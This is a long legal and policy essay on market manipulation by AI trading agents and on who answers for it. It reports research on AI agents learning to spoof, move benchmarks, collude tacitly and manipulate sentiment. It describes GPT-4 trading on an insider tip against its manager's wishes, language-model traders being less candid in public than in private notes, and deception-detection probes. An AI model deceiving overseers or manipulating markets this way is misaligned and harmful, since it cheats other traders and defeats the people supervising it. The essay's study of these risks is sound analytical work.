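The honest email is the hardest to judge. People try to influence public events all the time, and many have money at stake. Someone who bets on a candidate and then votes for them has some influence over the outcome, but nobody would call that fraud. The enforcement staff's phrase "direct or indirect influence" would cover this voter if read literally. It makes more sense to look for deception, payment or breach of a duty, and to let exchanges set stricter rules for people with real control, such as the mayor and the mayor's speechwriters.

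Secretly fixing an event is a much clearer case. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, said of conspiring to fix a golf game to win on a prediction market, "That's a crime", as quoted in Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case*. The four-part test for price manipulation fits less well, because once the mayor has said the phrase, $1 is the correct price for Yes. Prosecutors would do better to focus on the bribe or deception that led the mayor to say it.

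### Changing the source

An agent can also win by changing the source that the exchange uses to settle the contract, rather than the event itself. In November 2025, an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's online map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance while a Polymarket contract on the capture of a town depended on the map. The institute removed the edit but did not say whether the person responsible had placed a bet.

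In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter at *The Times of Israel*, wrote that gamblers had threatened him to try to get a report about a missile strike changed. Some had begun with emails that looked like ordinary requests for a correction. An agent could send hundreds of such requests under different names, and a reporter might think they came from independent readers who had noticed an error.

Contracts that depend on a count are vulnerable to manipulation too. If a video needs 10,000 more views by midnight, a program can supply them. The site's counter would correctly record the plays, even though nobody had watched the video.

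The CEA gives the CFTC a more specific charge when someone spreads false information. Section 6(c)(1)(A) prohibits sending a false report about market information or conditions that tends to affect a commodity's price, if the sender knows it is false or recklessly disregards the risk that it is. A fake temperature reading fits this fairly well. A doctored transcript is less certain, because a court would have to accept that a speech can be a commodity and that the transcript concerns market conditions. If the agent broke into a computer to change the source, prosecutors could also use the federal hacking law.

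An exchange can reduce these risks by choosing a settlement source that no single person can edit, checking a second source and waiting before it settles. A provider can separate trading from the tools that could affect an event. If Maria wants her agent to handle both her email and her trades, the provider should require her approval before the agent writes to anyone who could affect a contract she owns. It should also show her the contract beside the draft.

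## When the agent manipulates and no person intended it

In several earlier examples, Maria's agent found a profitable but misleading tactic that nobody had suggested. Software has also done this in experiments, though most of them used simulated markets.

### Learning to move a benchmark

Many contracts base their payments on a benchmark, a published reference price or interest rate. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg 2022, later published with Michael Wellman) simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark. One trader, the manipulator, also held outside contracts whose value depended on that benchmark.

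In some runs the manipulator followed a simple strategy that the researchers had written. In others it used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Manipulation reduced its earnings in the market but significantly increased its earnings from the benchmark. Anyone on the other side of the outside contracts tied to that benchmark would have lost. Avalon's traders made the same trade-off when they lost money on shares to profit from options.

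Nobody wrote the strategy the program learned, but the researchers gave the program outside contracts that created a reason to manipulate. An agent that holds only weather contracts has no such benchmark to move, but it can still gain by misleading other traders before the contracts settle.

David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, studied that risk in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). According to a summary by Warlick, a student who extended the work, an AI trader that seeks only to maximise profit may end up spoofing. Byrd also built a spoofing detector and used it to guide the program away from the tactic, so providers have at least one published precaution to copy.

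Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning trading agent control of a language model that posted to a social media feed read by other simulated traders. The agent learned to increase its profit by changing the tone of its posts. Real posts of this kind could break Rule 180.1 if they misled people about important facts. Investigators could check the posts against the facts without first establishing anyone's intent, which they cannot do with a cancelled bid.

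### Holding back without an agreement

Traders can also profit at other people's expense by competing less. Suppose two agents know that a contract trading at 40 cents is worth 52, and each contract either agent buys raises the price both pay by 0.01 cent. If each buys the amount that earns it the most given the other's purchases, both buy 400. The price rises to 48 cents and each agent makes $16. If both stopped at 300, the price would rise only to 46 cents and each would make $18.

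An agent that expects its rival to stop at 300 does better by buying 450. It then makes $20.25, while the rival makes $13.50. Human traders usually need some agreement or signal to resist buying more.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs could collude without communicating. They put two programs in a simulated market with a market maker, a "noise trader" who bought and sold at random, and investors who responded only to the price. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every action in every situation and updates it after each trade. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. It could not communicate with its rival and had no information that a rival existed.

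The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. That took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They measured collusion as:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Two agents that made $17 each in the example above would score (17 − 16)/(18 − 16) = 0.5. In the simulations, the average score stayed between 0 and 1 at every level of random trading, so the programs earned more than competitors would.

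The programs came to limit their trading in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors responded to price, they learned to trade cautiously as long as prices moved moderately. After a sharp price move, both traded aggressively for a while, which punished whichever program had caused it. When prices were noisier, the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error. A large order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck, and the program then scored large orders so low that it seldom tried them again. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

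Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers deny any agreement, communication or intent. This objection is largely right about current law. Dou and colleagues also say that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so it mostly leaves this behaviour unaddressed. Neither program placed a false order, and a person may lawfully buy 300 contracts instead of 400, so the trading would not be manipulation even if Maria had done it by hand.

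*Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) reports that learning programs can interfere with the signals that other programs learn from, which reduces the programs' profits as well as market efficiency and liquidity. Colliard, in *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, describes pricing algorithms that stop exploring too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices. Other investors get a worse market in all of these studies, although the programs' profits differ.

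### Language models under pressure to profit

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with no information about markets, a language model has been trained on text about spoofing, insider trading and the laws against them, so it may not need millions of attempts to find a prohibited tactic.

In Apollo Research's 2023 experiment, the best-known early test, GPT-4 received the merger tip and traded on it in roughly three-quarters of the runs, although it had been told that its manager disapproved of insider trading. It did so less often when it was under less pressure to perform. Instructions against illegal trading also reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, so a provider cannot rely on such instructions alone.

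GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers have continued to use the scenario. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo, included it in tests of whether deception can be detected from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Their best detector caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat. Such a detector might one day help investigators judge an agent's explanation for a trade, but it would not give them evidence of what Maria or anyone at the provider knew.

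Language models can also keep prices high without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers, and it set them above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. A provider could therefore encourage this behaviour by accident.

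*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested language-model trading on recorded Kalshi data for Bitcoin, New York's temperature and two football events. The agent used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and started each event with $1,000. It lost $110.62 in total, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. A conventional strategy that bought after unusual price falls made $66.68.

This test, unlike Prediction Arena, allowed orders that wait to be filled. But the other traders' activity was recorded in advance, so they could not react to the agent. A sham bid for 40,000 contracts would have persuaded nobody to pay more, so the agent could not have learned to profit from one. A provider that tested its own agent only on recorded data would miss the same problem, so it also needs a simulation in which other traders respond to the order book.

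### Prices in a market of AI agents

The case against an agent is harder to make if honest agents also produce wrong prices. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested how well language models combine what they know by trading. Three agents traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. Each had part of the information needed to determine which, and together they had all of it. An automated market maker took the other side of every trade and adjusted the price by a formula.

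In January 2026, eight models traded in teams of three in 1,772 markets. The median price of the winning contract was almost 1 in the two easier types of market, 0.73 in the second-hardest type, and 0.5 in the hardest, where the price was uninformative. The hardest type resembles a logic puzzle in which each player sees two of three clues and must infer the third from what the others do.

Galanis ran another 576 markets in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier types but not in the hardest, where prices were now close to 0.5 instead of close to the wrong outcome. A price far from the truth is therefore weak evidence of manipulation when AI agents do much of the trading, because the agents may have failed to work out what the other traders knew.

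The agents could also post public messages and write private notes to themselves. In 99% of markets, they revealed less in public on average than they wrote in private. Telling them to think strategically made no difference, but showing them the results of earlier markets increased direct deception. The agents became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets where trading would continue after round 3 or 6. Galanis concludes that they were following a pattern rather than a long-term plan. A human trader who lied at convenient moments would look calculating, but investigators should be careful about drawing the same inference from an agent's messages.

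The starting price had no detectable average effect, though it mattered in the hardest markets. Human traders do not always correct a distorted price either. Galanis cites a field experiment in which researchers randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets and still found an effect 60 days later.

### From simulation to a live exchange

None of these experiments shows an agent manipulating a live event-contract exchange or measures how often that happens. Even the real-money experiment by Zhang and colleagues could not have revealed spoofing, because it excluded waiting orders.

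Learning from scratch on a live exchange would also take too long, since 20 million periods would last about 570 years at one trade every 15 minutes. But Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. An agent trained that way could use a manipulative tactic on its first day of live trading, and the evidence of how it learned the tactic would be in the training records.

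Fees reduce the incentive to manipulate but don't remove it. Arora and Malpani told their agent that Kalshi charges 7% × price × (1 − price) per contract for an immediate trade. In the earlier example of the sham bid, the agent would pay fees of about $84 on buying 5,000 contracts at 40 cents, $87 on selling them at 46 cents, and nothing on the cancelled bid, which would reduce its $300 gain to $129.

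The experiments are more useful for judging what a provider could foresee. Since 2022, researchers have published evidence that programs told only to maximise profit can learn manipulative tactics. A specialist firm that sells such a program at the end of 2026 would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this risk.

### Before and after a warning

Suppose Maria's agent places its sham bids for a week before anyone notices. She asked it for profit and has looked only at her balance. She is not wilfully blind, because she suspects nothing. Asking for profit does not by itself make her reckless under Rule 180.1, since people ask human brokers for the same thing.

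The provider's position depends on what it knew. If its own tests had produced sham bids and it released the agent anyway, the CFTC would have a good case for recklessness. If it had never tested for them, the CFTC would have to argue that the published research made the danger obvious. The provider could reply that most of those studies used simple programs trained from scratch, whereas its agent uses a general language model. That defence is reasonable for a first incident, but each new experiment with language models weakens it.

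The exchange then phones Maria to tell her that her account has repeatedly placed large bids and cancelled them just after selling, and that this may be spoofing. Her response to the call matters more than her original instruction.

| Maria's response | Is she wilfully blind? | Is she reckless if it happens again? |
|---|---|---|
| She switches the agent off and asks the provider for an explanation | No | No, because the agent places no more orders |
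| She restarts it after the provider describes a fix and shows her test results | No | Probably not the first time |
| She leaves it running and forgets about the call | Probably not, because she is careless and not avoiding the truth | Probably |
| She leaves it running and blocks further messages from the exchange | Probably | Yes |

The warning must be specific and must reach Maria herself, not just an inbox that her agent manages. She would learn nothing about her agent from a general reminder that customers have to obey the rules.

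Even on the facts in the last row of the table, a spoofing case would not be easy. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but spoofing requires an intention to cancel the bid, and knowing that an agent will probably cancel is not quite the same as wanting it to. The CFTC's case would be much stronger if Maria had told a friend, "I'm leaving it on because those fake bids make money," because she would then have adopted the tactic as her own.

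A warning to the provider about one account applies to every account that uses the same model and instructions. If the provider repaired only Maria's agent and left 9,999 others unchanged, it could hardly claim that it did not expect the next complaint.

Cline rejects wilful blindness as an answer because an engineer may honestly not foresee what a system will learn. This argument is convincing for the first episode of manipulation but much less so after a warning. She also overstates the test when she says the doctrine requires a belief that wrongdoing is "substantially certain". The Supreme Court requires a belief that it is highly probable, as she notes in a footnote.

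### Looking for fault upstream

In a March 2026 letter to the CFTC, Cline proposes "upstream scienter": the agency would look for a guilty state of mind in the decisions people made before the agent traded. A firm might reward an agent only for short-term profit, train it in a simulation that never penalises misleading orders, or release it without monitoring or a kill switch. In her view, any of these choices can be culpable if the agent then manipulates a market.

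The table compares this proposal with current law and some alternatives, in the case where the provider of Maria's agent never tested it for sham bids.

| Standard | Is the provider liable for the first episode? | Is it liable if it ignores a warning and the bids continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific intent, as for price manipulation | No | Only with evidence that someone wanted the result |
| Recklessness, as under Rule 180.1 | Probably not | Probably |
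| Upstream scienter | Possibly, depending on its design and release decisions | Yes |
| Negligence | Yes, if a reasonable provider would have tested | Yes |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes |
| The EU's effect-based rule | Yes, if the law treats the orders as the provider's | Yes, and probably with a larger penalty |

Cline assumes that the CFTC must prove specific intent, either to create an artificial price or to use a manipulative device. This is true for price manipulation, but Rule 180.1, which she cites in support, covers anyone who acts "intentionally or recklessly". The gap she describes is therefore real but narrower than she suggests. It mainly protects people who had no warning and those whom the CFTC can charge only with spoofing or price manipulation.

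Courts can already consider decisions made before a trade. Coscia's intent was clear from the program he had commissioned, long before it placed most of its orders. Cline argues that an AI system that foreseeably manipulates can be a "device or contrivance" under section 6(c)(1) of the CEA. This would give courts a way to reach designers who did not ask for decoy orders but should have foreseen them.

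The Supreme Court's decision in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) is a serious obstacle to that reading. The Court held that nearly identical words in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act do not cover negligence, and Congress borrowed those words for the CEA in 2010. Lawyers normally treat failing to prevent a foreseeable result as negligence. The CFTC could use Cline's approach to identify reckless design decisions under present law, but it would probably need new legislation to go further.

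The proposal also fits some agents better than others. If a trading firm trains its own program, investigators can examine the reward the firm chose. The developer of Maria's agent trained a model for general tasks, and the provider later told it to make money. Neither firm chose a reward for trading, and each could say the other's decision was the important one.

Cline also relies on research into groups of agents that distort prices without coordinating. One of her sources, a 2000 paper by Rama Cont and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, is weak support because its traders communicate at random to form groups, and the members of each group trade alike. Galanis's experiment is closer to her concern because its AI agents collectively reached a wrong price. But a shared mistake is not manipulation, and it would be unfair to blame a designer for every wrong price.

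### A safe harbour for careful firms

Cline proposes that the CFTC presume a firm had no guilty state of mind if the firm recorded why it chose the agent's objective, kept records of the agent's training and tests, monitored the agent's live trading with automatic cut-offs, and reported significant changes to the exchange. The CFTC could rebut the presumption with evidence of intent.

The CFTC already has to prove scienter, so this presumption would add little unless it also raised the amount of evidence required. The records might be more useful than the presumption. A firm may now hesitate to write "this agent might spoof" because investigators could later quote it. A safe harbour would give the firm a reason to record the risk and then address it.

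The opposite danger is that firms produce the documents without making their agents safer. Cline suggests that exchanges check the paperwork and that independent auditors may help. However, she would have exchanges do this check when they certify each new contract. Exchanges list so many contracts that reviewing each agent once, and again after major changes, would be more practical.

Cline's plan covers only traders above certain volumes or frequencies, which might exclude Maria. The threshold would work better if it applied to a provider's customers as a group, because 10,000 small accounts can use the same faulty agent. Cline's suggested surveillance also looks for orders placed within microseconds, so it would miss most language-model agents, which take seconds or minutes to decide.

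### Negligence

Under a negligence standard, liability would depend on whether the provider took reasonable care. The SEC can already use such a standard under section 17(a)(3), but Congress would have to create one for manipulation of event contracts.

American courts sometimes follow Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a provider with 10,000 customers could prevent sham bids by spending $20,000 on tests. If each customer's agent has a 1% chance of one episode, and an episode costs other traders $300, the expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $300 = $30,000, so the provider should run the tests. For a provider with 100 customers, the expected harm would be only $300, and it would not have to spend the money under the same formula.

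This would cover the first episode of manipulation without requiring proof of what anyone knew. It would also encourage firms to test for manipulation, whereas a rule based on knowledge can reward firms for not testing.

The main objection is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires. Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that negligence suits algorithmic trading badly because even careful firms cannot predict how their programs will behave together. There is no standard test for manipulation by language-model agents, so a court might decide in hindsight that a firm should have run an experiment nobody had thought of. The CFTC could reduce this uncertainty by specifying a few tests, such as a simulated market whose traders react to large bids. It would then have to keep the tests up to date, which was one of the majority's objections to Regulation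 AT.

### Strict liability

Strict liability would make the provider answer for the harm however careful it had been. This would give the provider a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones a court would never have thought of. It would also discourage the provider from selling agents whose profits are smaller than the damage they do.

Spoofing is hard to define without intent. If the law removed the words about intending to cancel, it would prohibit a market maker's ordinary cancellations. A rule without an intent requirement would have to define spoofing by a pattern of conduct, such as cancelling a large bid within seconds of a sale on the other side, repeated a certain number of times. An agent could learn to evade that rule by waiting a little longer, and an honest trader could break it by accident.

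Returning the $300 gain seems fair even if everyone involved was innocent, because nobody should keep money made by misleading people. But returning the gain would deter very little if the exchange caught one episode in ten. The payment would have to be $3,000 to make the tactic unprofitable on average, which is a heavy penalty for somebody who did nothing wrong. A workable compromise would be to recover the profit without proof of fault and require proof of at least negligence for any larger payment.

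### Europe's effect-based rule

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, in force since 2016, comes close to that compromise. Under Article 12, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. The regulation expressly includes cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies. The definition does not mention intent, although EU law requires it for serious criminal offences.

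Maria's agent's bid for 40,000 contracts would probably meet this definition, because other traders took it as a sign of demand and paid more. The regulator would not need to find out who, if anyone, had planned to cancel the bid. The trader could avoid liability by showing both that the order had a legitimate reason and that it followed a market practice the regulator had accepted.

Fault still matters when the regulator chooses a penalty. The regulator can recover the profit, and it must consider how responsible the person was before setting a fine. National law must allow maximum fines of at least €5 million for an individual, so that judgment can greatly affect the size of the fine.

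The objection to an effect-based rule is that it can catch honest trading. DRW won its case largely because it wanted to trade at the prices it bid, but under the European definition, DRW itself would have had to justify those bids. Regulators have also formally accepted few market practices, so the defence is narrower than it appears.

The regulation covers financial instruments on European markets, not Maria's account on an American exchange, but Congress could borrow the definition for event contracts. Congress would still have to say whose order it is when an agent places one, because the European prohibition also applies to a "person". The definition would probably not cover the two programs in the collusion experiment, which raised their profits by buying less, because they sent no false signal and the price they produced came from orders they were willing to fill.

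## Deciding who answers: user, provider, developer, broker or exchange

Nobody can sue or fine Maria's agent, so a regulator or an injured trader has to connect its orders to a person or firm. Under the CEA, a person can be liable for their own acts, for the acts of someone who works for them, for helping or causing a violation, or for controlling the violator. Contracts and private lawsuits then determine who bears the financial loss.

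### Software as the user's instrument

The simplest approach is to treat the AI agent's order as the user's own act. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats software as an instrument. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A program cannot agree to anything, so it can be neither an agent nor a principal. If it malfunctions, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. The Restatement limits this view to computer programs "at present", and it dates from 2006, so a court could decide that newer software is different.

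Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The claim was for negligence, so the tribunal did not have to find that anyone had intended to mislead him.

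American contract law also treats the program as a tool. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without an individual's review. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-Sign Act has a similar rule. If Maria's agent buys 100 contracts at 3 a.m., she cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that she was asleep.

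The uniform act lets an individual avoid the legal effect of some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct the number. It gives no similar protection to someone whose own program makes the mistake.

These rules determine who owns the trade, and they are enough for prohibitions that do not depend on a state of mind, such as position limits. Spoofing requires intent, which an instrument does not have. Maria may not have intended the spoofing either, because her agent may decide to cancel a bid hours after she last thought about it. Direct liability for spoofing therefore requires a person who meant the bid to be a sham and used the agent to place it.

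That person could be Maria or someone at the provider, since both use the same instrument. Maria sets the goal and supplies the money, while the provider writes the standing instructions and runs the program. If an engineer wrote the sham bids into those instructions, it makes more sense to treat the bids as the provider's act than as Maria's.

### Liability for someone else's acts

Section 2(a)(1)(B) of the CEA makes principals liable for what people do on their behalf. CFTC Regulation 1.2, *Liability of principal for act of agent* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has the same wording. It treats the act of "any official, agent, or other person" who acts for an individual or firm "within the scope of his employment or office" as the individual's or firm's own.

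A principal can be liable for its agent's fraud without being at fault. In *Rosenthal & Company v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Posner (1986) upheld a $15,000 fine against Rosenthal, a futures broker, for fraud by Larry Pinckney, its branch manager in Kansas City. Pinckney ran investment pools that traded through Rosenthal, and he sometimes told his salesmen to withhold a document containing risk warnings until investors had posted their cheques. The court assumed that Rosenthal knew nothing about this. Pinckney was not Rosenthal's employee, but it was enough that he committed the fraud while acting as its agent.

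The CFTC has used the same principle in spoofing cases. It found ARB Trading Group vicariously liable, through two subsidiaries, for a trader's spoofing in soybean, cattle, copper and silver futures (CFTC, 2020). If an engineer at Maria's provider deliberately programmed sham bids as part of the job, the provider would be liable in the same way, even if its managers had forbidden the practice.

Holding one business liable for another's misconduct is harder. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Gibraltar Monetary Corp., Inc.* (2009), the currency broker FxCM paid Gibraltar a commission for referring customers. Gibraltar misled customers about the risks, and only 13 of its 273 clients made money. The court held that the Commodity Exchange Act follows the common law of agency, which requires both firms to consent to the relationship and the principal to control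 the agent. FxCM was not liable because its contracts disclaimed any agency and it did not hire, train or supervise Gibraltar's staff.

The Eleventh Circuit acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had held control unnecessary in *Dohmen-Ramirez v. CFTC* (1988), and that most of the CFTC's own decisions treated it as one factor among several. The answer for Maria's broker could therefore depend on where the CFTC sues.

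A broker that merely accepts the provider's customers resembles FxCM, while one that sells the agent under its own name, shares its fees and calls the provider its sales partner looks more like Rosenthal. Courts have counted a right to inspect another firm's books as evidence of control, so a broker that demands access to the provider's logs may strengthen the case that the provider is its agent. This gives brokers a reason not to ask for the logs, but a broker that refuses to look at them would still have a duty to supervise how its staff handle the account.

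### Can software be an "agent, or other person"?

The wording of section 2(a)(1)(B) suggests that it doesn't cover software. If it did, Maria might be strictly liable for whatever her AI agent did. The phrase "agent, or other person" implies that an agent is a person, and the section treats the act as the agent's as well as the principal's, which would have little purpose if the agent could never be liable. The Eleventh Circuit's reading also points to the common law of agency, which the Restatement limits to persons.

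A court would probably exclude software, and the best argument for including it is the section's purpose. Posner described the decision to call someone an agent as "purposive, policy-oriented". Strict liability encourages principals to monitor people who could not pay a fine themselves, and an AI agent can never pay one. But Posner also deferred to the CFTC's interpretation of the law, which would carry less weight now because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires courts to decide for themselves what a statute means.

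Including it would not solve the main problem. The section attributes one person's violation to another, and there is no spoofing to attribute without a guilty state of mind. A court would have to find that the software itself intended to cancel the bid, and then treat that intention as Maria's.

Cline argues that vicarious liability fails because an AI agent is not an employee. That reason is too narrow for the CEA, because Pinckney was not an employee either. The more serious obstacle is that an AI agent is not a legal person with a state of mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), suggest avoiding this obstacle by judging AI by objective standards of conduct and holding the people who use it responsible. Their approach could guide a new statute, but a court cannot remove the word "intent" from the spoofing ban.

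If the provider manages Maria's account, the provider may itself be her agent in the ordinary legal sense. The section covers anyone acting for "any individual", so a literal reading could make her strictly liable for a provider engineer's deliberate spoofing. She could argue that she had no power to direct the provider's staff, but that would help less in a court that did not require control. Fining her would do little to serve the section's purpose, because a retail customer has no practical way to monitor a software company. The CFTC would have a much better case against the provider.

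### Helping a violation and causing one

Section 13(a) of the CEA (in Title 7 of the U.S. Code) covers anyone who wilfully aids or abets a violation. The helper must know about the wrongdoing and want it to succeed.

Livingston (2013), in *Calle Gracey v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*, shows how much a broker can know without becoming an accomplice. Amaranth, a hedge fund, allegedly sold large numbers of natural gas futures in the last half-hour of trading to push down their settlement price. Once, it lowered the price by 29 cents and gained more than $29 million on other contracts. J.P. Morgan's futures business cleared Amaranth's trades and earned over $32 million in commissions. It could see the trades and knew that the exchange and the CFTC were investigating.

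The court dismissed the other traders' claim against J.P. Morgan. It accepted that the late sales strongly suggested manipulation, but J.P. Morgan had provided only routine clearing services for them. Livingston also found no authority for requiring a futures broker to monitor its customers constantly to prevent manipulation. Maria's broker would have a similar defence if it had seen several suspicious cancellations and kept processing her orders. It would lose much of that protection if its staff discussed the sham bids and raised her limits so she could place larger ones.

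Aiding and abetting also requires that someone else commit a violation. If neither Maria nor anyone at the provider intended the sham bid, the developer cannot have helped them commit spoofing. A general-purpose model is also much like the plastic cards in Posner's example. If a buyer turns ordinary cards into burglar's tools, the seller is liable, if at all, only as an accomplice.

Another clause in section 13(a) fits software better. It covers a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a violation if that person or someone else did it directly. Congress modelled the section on the federal criminal statute on accomplices, whose similar clause lets prosecutors charge someone who uses an innocent person to carry out a crime. An AI agent can take the innocent person's place, because liability under the clause depends on the guilt of whoever caused the act. A provider's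 engineer who programs sham bids could be liable even though Maria is innocent. The word "willfully" excludes people who were merely careless.

### Control persons

Section 13(b) makes a person who controls a violator liable to the same extent as the violator. The violator must be a "person", so Maria is not liable under this section merely because she controls software. The section is more useful against the individuals who run a provider. In the Gibraltar litigation, the trial court held two individuals at the firm liable under Section 13(b) and ordered them and a colleague to repay customers more than $2.75 million, although FxCM owed nothing.

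The CFTC must prove that the controlling person either knowingly induced the violation or did not act in good faith. Courts have generally found a lack of good faith where the person in charge had no reasonably adequate system of supervision or did not enforce it. Cline objects that "knowingly induced" brings back the need to prove a guilty state of mind. That is true of that test, but the CFTC can prove lack of good faith instead.

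Suppose an engineer secretly programmed sham bids, and the provider's founder had ended all testing to save money. The CFTC could pursue the founder under section 13(b) without showing that the founder knew about the bids. If the agent instead found the tactic by itself, the founder would not have controlled a violator, and bad supervision alone would not make the founder liable under that section.

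### Jitesh Thakkar's software

Jitesh Thakkar, a Chicago-area programmer, wrote trading software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it for spoofing in 2013. Prosecutors blamed Sarao for contributing to the flash crash of 2010, but the crash happened before the software was written. Thakkar had sat on a CFTC advisory subcommittee on high-frequency trading, and his company, Edge Financial Technologies, employed up to four developers.

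His company's program had a feature called Back-of-Book. The exchange filled orders at the same price on a first-come, first-served basis, and increasing an order sent it to the back of the queue. When enough other orders had joined the queue, the program reduced Sarao's order by one contract and then increased it by one, so that it lost its place. If anyone filled even part of the order, the program cancelled the rest. The order therefore stayed visible to other traders but was unlikely to trade.

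In 2018 the Justice Department charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*). The judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury then deadlocked, with ten of twelve jurors favouring acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges two weeks later (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

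Thakkar earned about $24,000 from the software, while Sarao made more than $13 million from illegal trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. The defence compared Thakkar to a phone salesman whose customer uses the phone to arrange a drug deal. The comparison is too generous to Thakkar, because a phone has many ordinary uses and a large order that avoids being filled seems to have few.

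The CFTC had also sued Thakkar and his company, Edge. Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*, describes a settlement in which the agency dropped its claims against Thakkar personally and cannot bring them again. Edge gave up $24,200 in gains and paid a $48,400 penalty. The order also barred the company for two years from programming for people who trade on regulated exchanges.

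*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Edge Financial Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) found that Edge knew Sarao planned to use the feature for spoofing. Its employees had watched him demonstrate what he wanted and had written in their specification that he "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. Edge agreed to the court's order without admitting the findings, so no court tested them at trial.

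There would rarely be evidence of this kind against the developer of the model inside Maria's agent. The developer sells the same model to many businesses, and its staff have probably never spoken to Maria or discussed her trades. The provider's position is closer to Edge's, especially if it gave the agent standing instructions to withdraw large bids as soon as anyone starts to fill them. In 2018 the CFTC's enforcement director promised to pursue people who make "tools designed to spoof" (CFTC (2018)), but an agent designed to make money is not such a tool merely because it can also spoof.

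### Ooki DAO and its token holders

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a court treated a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) as a legal person. A DAO is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run a program on a blockchain. The company bZeroX operated a trading program from 2019 to 2021, then handed control of it to the group that became Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the DAO ran an illegal trading platform, acted as an unregistered futures broker and failed to check its customers' identities.

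The DAO had no office or directors, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help-chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick rejected the argument, made by several outside groups, that software or a loose collection of token holders could not be a defendant. He reasoned that the token holders had formed an unincorporated association by joining together to govern the program by voting, and that the CEA's definition of "person" includes associations.

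Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's view that people join a DAO when they vote their tokens. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the decision to sue, objecting that nothing in the CEA made people liable because they had voted.

Nobody appeared in court for the Ooki DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who appeared might have been admitting membership, and with it personal liability. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment. He imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent bans on trading and registration, and ordered the DAO and its web-hosting companies to shut down its site (CFTC, 2023).

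The CFTC called the decision precedent-setting, but in a default judgment a court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations because nobody disputes them. Another court could reach a different conclusion if a DAO defended itself.

Collecting the penalty is also difficult. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* explains that it is hard to connect tokens with real people, and it is unclear whether the CFTC was ever paid. Identified members may be more vulnerable. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a private case over money hackers stole from users of the same trading program, a federal judge in California allowed claims that token holders were partners, who can be personally liable for the whole debt.

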